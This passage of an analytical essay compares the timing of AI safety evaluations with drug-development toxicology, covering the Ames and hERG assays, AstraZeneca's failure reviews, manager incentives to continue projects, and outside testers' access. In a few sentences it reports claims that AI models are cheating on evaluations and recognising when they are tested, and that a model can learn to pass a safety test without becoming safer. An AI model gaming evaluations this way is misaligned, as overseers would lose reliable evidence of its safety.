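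An AI developer would have the same problem if it judged its early tests by the number of failures. If it starts screening every checkpoint, more checkpoints will fail, whether or not the released models become safer. The amount of training it had to repeat and the number of serious faults it found just before release would be better measures.

### The cost of rejecting too much

Most companies first used front-loading to discard unpromising molecules quickly, by running cell tests during discovery. *Toxicology Strategies for Drug Discovery* (2016) objects that this approach has a considerable opportunity cost. It describes refinements to the industry's "fail early, fail often" principle, arguing that an early result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the drug will reach the blood and tissues at a useful dose.

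Losing good drugs is one such drawback, because false alarms add up over a series of tests as they do over repeated checks of a model. If a compound must pass five independent cell tests, each of which wrongly fails 10% of harmless compounds, the company will reject 41% of the harmless ones. It will probably never discover the mistake, because nobody gives a rejected compound to patients.

Almost anything is toxic in a large enough dose. McKim recommended comparing the concentration at which a compound harms cells with the concentration at which it has the desired effect. Suppose compound A harms cells at 50 units and works at 0.05, while compound B harms them at 100 units and works at 10. A is probably the better candidate, even though it harms cells at a lower concentration, because its safety margin (the ratio of the two concentrations) is 1,000, compared with only 10 for B.

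The other drugs a patient takes can matter just as much. The allergy drug terfenadine could damage the heart if its blood level rose too high, and patients often took it with an antifungal or antibiotic that raised the level by blocking its breakdown. Tsaioun and colleagues report that terfenadine's withdrawal cost an estimated $6 billion, and they argue that newer tests could have found the problem early in preclinical development.

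An AI model's conditions of use are the equivalent of a drug's dose and the other drugs taken with it. A moderate score on a cyberattack test may be acceptable for a chatbot with filters, but not for the same model with web access, a large computing budget and permission to run its own code. This is another reason to state a screen's domain of validity, as Scannell and Bosley recommend.

### Testing in tiers

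Companies responded to these problems by testing in tiers, using more realistic and expensive tests as fewer compounds remained. In McKim's scheme, the first tier uses hardy cells that grow for one to three days in plates of 96 small wells. Chemists modify the molecules based on the results, then test them again.

Compounds that do well move to a second tier, which tests for damage to the heart or genes and for interactions with other drugs, and predicts the results of a 14-day study in rats. Once the company has chosen a candidate, it compares the drug's effects on animal and human tissue, partly to decide which species to use in the formal safety studies. Liver cells taken fresh from animals or people would give more realistic results, but they are too scarce, variable and expensive to use in the first tier.

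A bad result in one of these tests usually changes the direction of the chemistry and seldom ends the project, according to Tsaioun and colleagues. In one antimalarial project, a promising family of molecules affected both hERG, a channel that helps control the heartbeat, and an enzyme the nervous system needs. The chemists tested repeatedly to find which parts of the molecules were responsible, and redesigned them until they had a candidate with acceptable safety in animals. Industry toxicologists now often describe their aim as improving the design of drugs, not just finding failures earlier.

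This part of drug development most resembles AI development because the developer can still fix a candidate that tests badly. A misuse screen after each round of post-training could serve the same purpose as the chemists' repeated tests. But a drug's structure is fixed once the company nominates it, so later tests examine the same molecule. An AI model keeps changing, so one that passed a test in March may have learned a dangerous skill by May.

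### AstraZeneca's reviews

AstraZeneca has published unusually detailed figures on its failed drugs. Between 2001 and 2010, the company stopped 48 of its 198 candidates (24%) for safety reasons after starting the animal studies regulators require but before giving the drug to people. Roberts and colleagues worked out how long each problem had taken to appear, to see whether an earlier test could have caught it.

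In at least 40% of the 48 cases, organ damage or unexplained deaths appeared within two weeks of repeated dosing. Another 10% involved sudden risks to the heart or circulation, which the company found by remotely monitoring dogs during the formal studies. Its earlier pilot studies usually missed both kinds of problem because they used few animals, gave repeated doses for only seven days, and did not normally include heart monitoring. In 8% of cases, two weeks of dosing would have been too short to reveal the problem, and in 23% it was unclear from the records whether two weeks would have been long enough. The remaining 19% failed for other reasons, such as damage to genes.

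AstraZeneca then extended the pilot studies to at least 14 days, with three dose levels and an untreated group, and began heart monitoring earlier. The new design needed about 24 rodents and as few as eight larger animals. Chemists also had to make more of each compound earlier. Roberts and colleagues expected the change to reduce animal use overall, since fewer failing candidates would reach the larger formal studies.

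They estimated that the changes could halve safety failures at the formal stage, from 24% to 12%. In their model of 100 projects, this raised the number of approved drugs from 4 to 5. The gain is smaller than those whole numbers suggest, because the share of candidates that pass the stage would rise from 76% to 88%, a relative increase of about 16%, which would turn 4 drugs into 4.6.

The model also assumes that the success rates of all other stages stay the same. This assumption is reasonable if a team that loses a compound early can replace it with a safer one. If the project instead ends a few months sooner, the company saves money but gains no extra drug.

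Regulators required the formal animal studies before the first human trial, whatever happened in the pilot studies. AstraZeneca could therefore treat the timing of its extra tests mainly as a question of cost. An AI developer can do the same only if it keeps people from using a new model until someone has tested it.

Running an animal study earlier does not make it more accurate. Filipova and colleagues cite an industry consortium's comparison of animal and human results, in which animal tests had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. Only 43% of their positive results were correct. These figures cover only drugs that went on to human trials, because nobody knows how the rejected drugs would have affected people. An AI developer could learn how a flagged checkpoint would have turned out, at least with small models, by finishing the training of a copy and testing the result.

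AstraZeneca also changed much more than its toxicity tests. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that safety problems had ended more than half of those it stopped. The paper proposed five conditions for success: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. It said that a company also needs the right culture to make good decisions, and that it was too early to tell whether the new approach was working.

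A 2018 follow-up reported that the share of nominated candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova and colleagues found that 78.3% of AstraZeneca's 102 drugs in human trials failed in the later period, compared with 87–95% in the other datasets from the 2000s and 2010s.

No one can tell how much of this came from earlier safety tests. Filipova and colleagues note in their letter that the company also changed how it chose targets, predicted doses, used biological markers and selected patients, and that it adopted new tests on human tissue. The statistics company Cytel says AstraZeneca also used a quantitative method to decide whether to continue projects, from preclinical studies to the end of Phase II.

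AstraZeneca had also started from a success rate below the industry average, so some improvement was likely even without a new strategy. Everyone who wrote the follow-up was an employee and shareholder of the company.

By the earlier estimate, if the safety tests had halved failures in the formal animal studies, as Roberts and colleagues hoped, and changed nothing else, the success rate would have risen from 4% to about 4.6%. The tests may have helped more, since a safer drug can also do better in human trials, but most of the rise to 19% probably had other causes. To measure the effect of early testing properly, a company would need to assign similar projects at random to early or late testing.

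AI developers who compare their models before and after a change in testing will face the same problem. Besides being screened for safety earlier, a new model usually has different training data, more computing power and better safeguards, so any of these changes could explain a fall in harmful answers.

### Crop chemicals and computer chips

Makers of weedkillers and other crop-protection chemicals also search through many thousands of compounds for each product and must show that the product is safe. Unlike drug companies, which have to rely on cells and animals until they are allowed to treat people, they can test a compound on its real target from the start. A researcher can spray a tray of weeds and see within days or weeks whether they die. Safety is harder to judge early, since a chemical that kills weeds may also harm fish or bees, or remain in the soil for years.

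AI developers partly share this advantage. They can question the actual model instead of testing another species in its place, and they can repeat the test thousands of times a day. But as with drug screening, mass screening of this kind suits small trial runs better than finished models.

Chipmakers test much closer to the end of production. They make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then check each chip's circuits with fine needles before cutting up the wafer. They package only the chips that pass, and test them again afterwards because some faults appear only after packaging or under heavier use. In a hypothetical case where the wafer test costs 5 cents per chip and packaging costs $1, the test saves money if it catches faults in more than 5% of chips. Manufacturers can also repair some faulty memory chips, which often have spare cells that can be switched on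 to replace defective ones.

The useful idea for AI is to test just before a step that is expensive or hard to reverse, such as the main pretraining run or the publication of a model's weights. However, an early test may be a weaker guide to the finished model than a wafer test is to the finished chip, because packaging leaves a chip's circuits unchanged, while post-training can give a model new abilities and habits. Chipmakers also produce so many chips that they can quickly count how many pass on the wafer but fail in the package, and adjust the test. A developer that releases a few frontier models a year would need a long time to learn as much about the errors of its own early tests.

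## Validation studies: how standard assays change the timing of tests

Companies can learn how often a test is wrong much faster if the whole industry runs it and shares the results. Drug companies have done this with *assays*, laboratory tests that follow a fixed procedure to measure one property of a substance. In a *validation study*, researchers run an assay on substances whose effects they already know and count the mistakes.

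A standard assay is easier to run early. Laboratories use the same materials and instructions, so the price falls. A company can hire a contract laboratory instead of building its own, and the company's chemists can compare a new result with thousands of old ones.

Regulators also make early testing more attractive. Suppose a regulator requires a $5,000 assay before the first human trial, a company spends $1 million on each candidate before then, and it drops the 10% of candidates that fail. Testing 100 candidates at the start costs $500,000 and saves $10 million. The company saves this money even if the assay is a mediocre predictor of harm in patients, because the early result only has to match the later one. It usually will, since the molecule and the procedure are the same.

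### The Ames test

The Ames test measures whether a substance causes mutations, which can lead to cancer. It uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a damaged gene that leaves them unable to make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A technician puts the bacteria on a plate with very little histidine and adds the substance. Most cannot multiply, but occasionally a new mutation repairs the gene, and the repaired bacterium grows into a visible colony. If treated plates have clearly more colonies than untreated ones, the substance causes mutations. The test takes a few days, whereas the rodent cancer studies it substitutes for take two years, according to *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*.

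Early bacterial tests missed most known carcinogens because many chemicals become dangerous only after the liver converts them into something else, and bacteria have no liver. *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay* (Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini, 2010) describes how researchers solved this in the early 1970s by adding an extract of rodent liver to the plate. Various carcinogens that had looked harmless then tested positive.

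Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the test in 1973 and offered to post the bacteria to anyone who wanted them. Neither Ames nor the university patented them, and by the late 1970s more than 2,000 laboratories had requested them. He also published detailed instructions. Other researchers sent coded samples from the same batch of chemicals to several laboratories to check whether their results agreed. The US Environmental Protection Agency organised a review in which 196 scientists read the published papers on 23 assays. The field settled on a small set of the nearly 200 assays that existed then for routine use.

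The test became OECD guideline 471 and part of ICH S2, the 1990s international guideline on genetic damage from drugs. A draft revision of ICH S2, circulated by the European drug regulator, EMEA (2008), gave companies two options for the standard set of tests, both including a bacterial mutation test.

Companies now run the Ames test while they are still choosing molecules. *Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century Beyond Environmental Chemicals* (Rovida, Asakura and colleagues, 2015) reports that almost all of them use laboratory methods to look for genetic damage early in development. Claxton and colleagues cite figures that suggest early testing has had an effect: about 7% of 525 marketed drugs caused mutations in bacteria, compared with 22% of 100 randomly chosen commercial chemicals. The comparison is rough because the drug figure leaves out several groups, including cancer drugs that kill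 cells.

The test's accuracy depends on which chemicals are tested. *Mutagenicity of carcinogenic heterocyclic amines in Salmonella typhimurium YG strains* reports that validation studies on more than 2,000 chemicals put its sensitivity at about 70–90%. Its specificity can be much lower. In one analysis of 48 chemicals, which used a statistical rule to define a positive result, the test was positive for 21 of the 23 that caused cancer in rodents but negative for only 9 of the 25 that did not. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared the test and three other assays on 73 chemicals. Each agreed with the rodent results for only about 60% of the chemicals, and the four did not compensate for one another's errors.

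Some of the Ames test's errors are predictable. Claxton and colleagues note that a positive result predicts cancer in rodents well for some chemical families, such as aromatic amines, and less well for others, such as chlorinated compounds. The test is also known to miss some nitrosamines. In an early study described in *Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing*, 9 of 18 nitrosamines that cause cancer in rodents tested negative.

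An early test can be worth running even if it adds little to the final verdict. *Evaluation of the standard battery of in vitro genotoxicity tests* (Luijten, van Benthem and colleagues, 2024) covers 309 chemicals that had been through the Ames test and two kinds of test on mammalian cells. The Ames result barely changed predictions of genetic damage in animals once both mammalian results were known. But it was informative on its own, and a company can get it before paying for the mammalian tests.

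Standard tests are hard to remove once regulators have adopted them. Rovida and colleagues observe that toxicologists tend to add new methods without giving up the old ones. Many regulators have cut the standard set from three laboratory tests to two, but European rules for pesticide residues in groundwater still require a third, a mutation test on mammalian cells. Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites*, argue that this third test leads to needless animal studies. It was positive for 17 of the 18 materials they examined, but the follow-up animal studies were negative.

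This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the authors work for pesticide makers and they had asked companies for cases in which the third test gave a positive or unclear result. In November 2025, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025) published slides that still raised the question of whether the third test catches any harmful substances that the Ames test misses.

### The hERG assay

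After each heartbeat, potassium flows out of heart muscle cells through a channel called hERG, which helps reset the cells for the next beat. A drug that blocks the channel slows the reset. The delay lengthens the *QT interval*, a stretch of the heart's electrical trace, and occasionally triggers a fatal rhythm called torsades de pointes.

To run the assay, a laboratory grows cells that have been given the human hERG gene. A technician attaches a fine glass electrode to a single cell, a method called *patch clamp*, and measures the current through its channels while adding increasing amounts of the drug. The main result is the concentration that blocks half the current. Dividing it by the concentration of free drug in patients' blood gives a safety margin. If 300 units block half the current and patients have 10 units of free drug in their blood, the margin is 30.

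*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies withdrew at least four drugs linked to torsades, including terfenadine, between 1997 and 2001. In response, the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common rules for drug regulators, published two guidelines in May 2005. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (Lester, 2021) explains that S7B covers the hERG assay and animal studies, while E14 recommends a dedicated study of the QT interval in people. From May 2005 until at least 2021, no new drug left the market because of torsades.

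Companies start checking for hERG problems well before the formal study. Patch clamp is too slow and expensive to use on every early molecule, so they first use software that predicts the result from a molecule's structure. Ogura, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Support Vector Machine model for hERG inhibitory activities*, trained such a program on results for more than 291,000 compounds from four databases. In cross-validation, it identified about 72% of the compounds that block the channel. The program was 98% accurate overall, but labelling every compound harmless would have been 97% accurate, because so few block the channel.

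The accuracy of the hERG assay depends on the margin a company demands. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* (Valentin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) lists several validation studies. One took 39 drugs from American and European approval documents and compared each drug's hERG results with its effect on the QT interval in people.

| A drug fails if its margin is below | Sensitivity | Specificity |
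|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 96% |
| 30 | 57% | 92% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 100 catches few extra drugs but produces many more false alarms. According to *Prediction of Thorough QT study results using action potential simulations*, a threshold of 45 gave a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 88%.

Valentin and colleagues also describe a larger set of 150 drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In human studies, 43 of them lengthened the QT interval, and 28 of those had shown no sign of this in any hERG, heart-tissue or animal test. However, only nine of the 28 had results from all three kinds of test, and half of the 28 lengthened the interval by less than 10 milliseconds. Companies had probably also dropped the strongest hERG blockers before applying to the FDA, so many of the assay's successes would be missing from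 the data.

Results can vary even when laboratories follow a standard procedure. Alvarez Baron, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-laboratory comparisons of manual patch clamp hERG data generated using standardized protocols*, compared measurements of 28 drugs from five laboratories. Even after they adjusted for steady differences between laboratories, results for the same drug could vary about fivefold. One laboratory's repeat measurement of the heart drug dofetilide was 7.6 times its first. If passing required a safety margin of 30, the same drug could pass one day with a margin of 60 and fail another day with a margin of 20.

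### Useful drugs lost to a blunt test

Blocking hERG is not always dangerous. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks the channel without causing torsades because it also blocks other channels in a way that cancels out the effect. Arsenic trioxide, a cancer drug, can cause dangerous rhythms without blocking hERG directly. The specificities in the table are high partly because they measure how well the assay predicts a longer QT interval, and the assay predicts torsades less well.

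Companies have probably abandoned good drugs as a result. Iwan and colleagues cite an estimate from the early years of the guidelines that companies abandoned up to 60% of new compounds that tested positive for hERG block. Some of those compounds would have been dangerous, and nobody has formally investigated how many were safe. Lester also thinks companies may have stopped developing some useful drugs too soon. Dropping them may still have made business sense, because a company with several similar molecules can pick one that regulators will not question.

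In 2013, regulators, companies and universities proposed a broader approach, the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay, or CiPA. It has four parts:

- measuring a drug's effect on several heart channels, not just hERG
- feeding the results into a computer model of a human heart cell
- checking the prediction on heart cells grown from human stem cells
- looking for signs on volunteers' heart traces that effects on other channels offset the hERG block

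*Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* found that the computer model's score generally did better than the alternatives on 28 drugs whose risk was already known. But the model needs a lot of computing, and *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival claim that simply adding up a drug's effects on a few channels predicts the risk about as well.

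The old standard also kept researchers focused on hERG. Iwan and colleagues reviewed 155 studies that built prediction software for heart channels between 2001 and mid-2026, and 137 of them covered hERG alone. Public data on two other important channels had been good enough to use for years. They attribute the focus on hERG to habit, the greater supply of hERG data and the lack of any requirement to look beyond hERG.

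Regulators are gradually giving laboratory results more weight. Under revised guidance, a company with clearly negative hERG and animal results can sometimes avoid a full QT study in people. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* (Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues, 2026) describes wider changes in the United States. A 2022 law removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials. In 2025 the FDA published a plan to rely less on animals, beginning with monoclonal antibodies (drugs made from immune proteins). Its drug centre has since described its experience with the alternatives and recommended ways to use them more. Even so, company studies of a drug's effects on vital organs almost always include animals.

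### What AI has in place of assays

The nearest equivalents in AI are public benchmarks. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, HarmBench measures compliance with harmful requests, and RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model completes a sentence abusively. The Frontier Model Forum also lists LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research, among the benchmarks that developers commonly used in 2025. Like Ames's bacterial test, these benchmarks are cheap and widely available, so a developer can run them on any checkpoint that can answer the questions.

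AI developers have not agreed on how to run safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they set up and score the same benchmark in different ways, which makes comparisons unreliable. A toxicity score also depends on the classifier used to detect toxic text, so a developer can change the score by switching classifiers, without changing the model.

Elicitation causes a similar problem. Much like liver extract in the Ames test, it brings out a danger that the plain test would miss. But the extract is part of the standard Ames procedure, whereas one AI developer may give a model a single attempt at each question and another may give it tools, worked examples and time to reason. The best elicitation methods also keep improving, often soon after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin for better elicitation, or treating a result as valid only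 for a limited time.

Many benchmarks have also become too easy, a problem known as *saturation*. If two models have true accuracies of 95% and 97%, a test of 100 questions cannot reliably tell them apart, because chance alone could put the first model's score between about 91% and 99%. A saturated capability screen cannot sort finished models, because all of them score high enough to be sent for in-depth study. It might still be useful on early checkpoints that do not yet score near the top.

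High scores may also come from *contamination*, which happens when test questions get into the training data. In July 2026, Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the network company Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking" in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Karbasi said that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. Cisco had built its own private test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

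Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the screening test. If a model has memorised the answers to a hazardous-knowledge test, its score will overstate the danger, and the developer will waste money on a closer study. A model trained on the requests in a misuse test may refuse all of them and still help someone who asks for the same thing in other words, so the test will make it look too safe.

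### Whether benchmark scores predict harm

There is little evidence on how standard assays change the timing of tests. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Cybersecurity tests, for example, usually consist of puzzles that resemble only part of a real attack. Biology tests don't account for obstacles outside the model, such as the difficulty of getting dangerous materials.

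The 2026 studies by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and by Desai and colleagues, described earlier, compared benchmarks with one another. Such comparisons can show whether two tests measure the same thing, but not whether either test predicts misuse.

It is hard to validate tests against real misuse because serious cases are rare and developers may never hear of them. Heart researchers had the same difficulty with torsades, which almost never occurs during drug trials, so they used the QT interval as a substitute. In AI, the substitute could be an in-depth evaluation, such as a human uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using results from realistic attack simulations to decide what score on a cheaper test should cause concern.

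One developer would struggle to validate a cheap screen alone. If five of its models had failed an in-depth evaluation and the screen had flagged four of them, it would estimate the screen's sensitivity at 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Several developers could pool their results, as the drug companies did.

Validation studies would need to include models that failed. Most released models have been retrained until they passed, so a study limited to them would have the same gap as the FDA's heart data. AI developers can avoid this gap more easily than drug companies, because they can save a failing checkpoint and test it again years later. They could also build reference models, as chemists use substances with known effects. A model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, could serve as the safe example, and a copy trained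 on the removed material as the unsafe one.

### Common tests and training to pass them

If developers knew which test a regulator or customer would eventually ask for, they would have a reason to run it early, as drug companies do with the hERG assay. Standard tests would also help outside evaluators. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a slow connection shared with other testers. They could use that time better if they had a test that was ready to run and past results for comparison.

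The objection is that developers can train their models to pass a fixed public test. Drug companies also design molecules to pass the hERG assay, but a molecule that does not block the hERG channel lacks the hazard the assay tests for. An AI model can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer, and it may also recognise the test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

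Secret questions make it harder to train for the test, but they can be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would use serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1–2 million before anyone ran it. A secret test would also be harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

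These problems come mostly from publishing the questions, and a standard can specify the procedure without publishing them. The laboratories that validated the Ames test knew the method but received coded samples. An AI standard could likewise publish its scoring rules, elicitation methods and a practice set, while an outside body kept the real questions secret and replaced them regularly. Developers could run the practice set on every checkpoint and the secret set only at important gates. If a model refused 99% of the harmful requests in the practice set but only 80% of equally difficult secret ones, its developer would have good reason to suspect that it had trained the model to pass the test.

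## Comparisons between companies: who runs the tests and who stops a project

An early test helps only if someone acts on a bad result. That person usually works for the company developing the product and may have a lot to lose by stopping the project. Economists have studied this problem in drug development, where a company must decide after each trial whether to pay for the next one, and public records show its decision.

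### Cancer drugs at large and small companies

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. Mature companies, which had drugs on the market or close to it, ran 139 of the projects. Early-stage companies, which had no drug on sale and annual revenue of no more than $30 million, ran the other 96. Many of these companies had only one drug in development.

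The table divides the early-stage companies into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

| | Mature | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Early-stage companies took more of their drugs into Phase II, but tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients in those trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. At the early-stage companies with more cash, the figure was 4%.

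Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to an *agency problem*, a conflict between the managers who run a company and the shareholders who own it. In their model, shareholders do best if the company runs a Phase II trial only when

pX − I ≥ A.

Here p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. But a manager whose only drug fails may lose a job, or years of expertise in that drug. The manager therefore adds a private benefit, b, and continues when

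pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose that X is $100 million, the trial costs $25 million and the drug would sell for $5 million today. Shareholders would want at least a 30% chance of success, but a manager with a private benefit of $10 million would go ahead at 20%. The private benefit term can also represent honest over-optimism, which affects the decision in the same way.

Executives at large companies can drop a weak drug more easily because they have many to choose from and gain about as much from one as from another. Cash matters because a company that has it can run a trial without having to persuade investors, who can refuse to pay.

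Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence for the alternative explanation that small companies were pursuing riskier drugs with larger potential payoffs. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, measured by how many earlier drugs worked in the same way, and allowing for market size made no difference. The early-stage companies' successful drugs also sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for the other group's, although the early-stage average covers only seven drugs.

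The agency account doesn't explain why only 8% of the early-stage companies' original candidates reached Phase III in the time allowed, compared with 16% of the mature companies'. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and the small companies had merely been less strict about which to continue, they would have advanced the same good drugs along with some weak ones, so about the same share of their candidates should have reached Phase III. A lack of money for large trials could explain some of the gap, but the companies with more cash did worst of all, with one drug out of 41. The small companies' drugs were probably weaker to begin with, or their trials were less well run.

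### Weaker drugs or a lower bar

In *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) tried to separate these explanations. They studied 3,311 projects that began preclinical research in the United States between 1980 and 1994, and followed them until 2005. They examined the decision one step earlier, when a company chooses which compounds to test in people.

A company whose drugs usually succeed in trials may be good at finding drugs, or it may test only the compounds most likely to succeed. Arora and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the average quality of each type of company's compounds and the lowest chance of success at which it would start human trials. In their model, that minimum equals the cost of the trials divided by the value of an approved drug. To separate the two estimates, they assumed that commercial facts, such as market size and the number of competitors,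 affect a company's minimum but not whether the drug works.

| Estimate | Established drug companies | Biotech companies founded before 1988 | Newer biotech companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compounds tested in people | 57% | 44% | 30% |
| Lowest acceptable chance of success | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Average chance of success | 27% | 19% | 7% |

The newer biotech companies had the lowest standard for starting human trials, yet they sent the smallest share of their compounds into them. According to the model, this is because their compounds were worse on average. The gap in quality remained after Arora and colleagues adjusted for the number and range of each company's projects.

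The evidence for lower standards is weaker. If newer and older biotech companies had the same standards, a difference this large would still appear about 9% of the time. The difference between newer biotech companies and established drug companies was not statistically significant in the full model either.

Arora and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the quality gap. Biotech companies may be less good at developing drugs, or their products may face stricter regulatory requirements. Their managers may also push weak compounds forward, as Guedj and Scharfstein argue, or misjudge them, or like risk. Arora and colleagues cannot tell from their model which of these explanations apply, so the agency problem plausibly explains part of the difference between companies but is unlikely to explain all of it.

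Having many projects also mattered less than Guedj and Scharfstein's account might suggest. When Arora and colleagues simulated adding about 46 projects to a company's total, its bar and success rate hardly changed. The older biotech companies had nearly the same bar as the established companies. By then they had products to protect and formal methods for choosing projects, which may make a company more willing to stop a project than having many projects does.

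### Large companies also find it hard to stop

In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2024) studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. The average phase finished almost a year late. Longer delays made companies less likely to end a project, even though a delay uses up patent life and money and so should, if anything, make them more willing to give up. An increase in delay of one standard deviation lowered the chance that a company would end the project by 4 percentage points, from a usual rate of 31%.

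Guenzel and Liu tested whether companies were simply putting up with delays on their best drugs. They isolated delays caused by congestion at hospitals running many other trials, which has little to do with a drug's quality. The effect was about as large with these delays alone. It was twice as strong when the chief executive who had started the phase was still in charge at the end, and it was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. A shortage of other drugs to develop did not explain the effect, so even a company with plenty of alternatives can become attached to a project.

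Pay can have a similar effect. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied 3,802 projects at 42 of the largest drug companies. The share of these companies that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Where companies paid managers this way, drugs from their own laboratories did worse than drugs they had licensed from others in Phase II, but not in Phase I or Phase III. Da Rin and colleagues think this is because a team entering Phase II knows much more about its drug's weaknesses than senior managers do, and can keep quiet about them.

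Hal Barron, then head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca's review of its own failures found that, of 28 drugs that failed in Phase II because they did not work well enough, five had entered that phase on weak evidence. The reviewers suspected that yearly targets were one reason.

In the early 2000s, Eli Lilly tried to change the incentive by setting up Chorus, a small, largely independent unit that took candidate drugs through the first human trials. Chorus looked for the cheapest study that could show whether a drug was likely to work, and hired contractors to do most of it. Lilly's main organisation ran the large trials of the drugs that passed, while Chorus moved on to other candidates. Chorus's staff therefore had less to lose from a failed drug than a team that had spent years on it and hoped to take it to market.

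An AI company could copy this by having a team outside the product group run its safety screens, with its own budget and no bonus for launching on time. The team would also need the authority to hold up training, or at least direct access to someone who has it. Otherwise the product group could continue training even if the team found faults early.

### Is a flagship model like an only drug?

A frontier developer usually pays for its own safety tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. Its next flagship model can resemble a small drug company's only drug, because the developer may have enough computing power for just one full pretraining run, and investors and customers may already be expecting the result. Large cash reserves would not be reassuring, since the early-stage cancer companies with more cash were less likely to stop a project.

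But the comparison is loose. Leading developers already sell earlier models, and some belong to companies with large businesses outside AI, so one failed model would not normally put them out of business. In this respect they are closer to mature drug companies. There are also far too few frontier developers to repeat Guedj and Scharfstein's study to see whether those with fewer products are more reluctant to stop a project.

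Developers can usually retrain a model that fails a safety test, so a manager who badly wants to launch is more likely to accept a quick fix, a shorter retest or a generous reading of an unclear result than to launch despite the failure. Outsiders would find these shortcuts much harder to spot than a drug company's decision to start a Phase II trial.

The two industries differ most in who is harmed by a mistake. When a small company takes a weak drug into Phase II, its shareholders lose most of the money, and a regulator must still approve the drug before it goes on sale. Guenzel and Liu found that the extra drugs approved because of companies' excess commitment caused no statistically significant rise in harmful side effects. An unsafe AI model could hurt people who have no connection with the developer, perhaps before any outsider has tested it. Shareholders might want to release it as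 much as managers do. If so, aligning managers' interests with those of shareholders, which would help in Guedj and Scharfstein's model, would not make the public safer.

Their formula still helps show how the timing of a test affects whether anyone acts on it. Suppose a finished model will be worth $100 million if it proves fit for release and nothing otherwise, and that managers gain a further $20 million in private benefits by continuing. The amounts left to spend are the invented ones used earlier to value a screen.

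| Time of the test | Still to spend | Shareholders continue if the chance of success is at least | Managers continue if it is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | $80 million | 80% | 60% |
| Later checkpoint | $50 million | 50% | 30% |
| Just before release | $5 million | 5% | 0% |

If a test put the chance of success at 40%, even the self-interested managers would stop at the early checkpoint, but not at the later one. Just before release, they would continue whatever the result, and the shareholders would stop only if it were terrible. Early bad news is therefore easier to act on, but because it is uncertain, anyone who wants to continue has a defensible reason to wait for the next test.

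A developer choosing among small trial runs and data mixtures resembles a large drug company with many candidate drugs. Nobody's career depends on any single candidate, so a bad score should be enough to drop it.

### Outside testers

If a company can't be trusted to judge its own product, someone else could test it. Independent organisations already test many frontier models, but only with the developers' permission. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to keep on good terms with the companies. He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

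The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Some testers get more than 20 working days, and others get no access until the model is public. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and rerun them.

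The paper divides access into three levels:

- At the first, testers can send the model prompts and read its answers, but they learn little about how the developer built it.
- At the second, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it.
- At the third, they have full access to its internals, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information.

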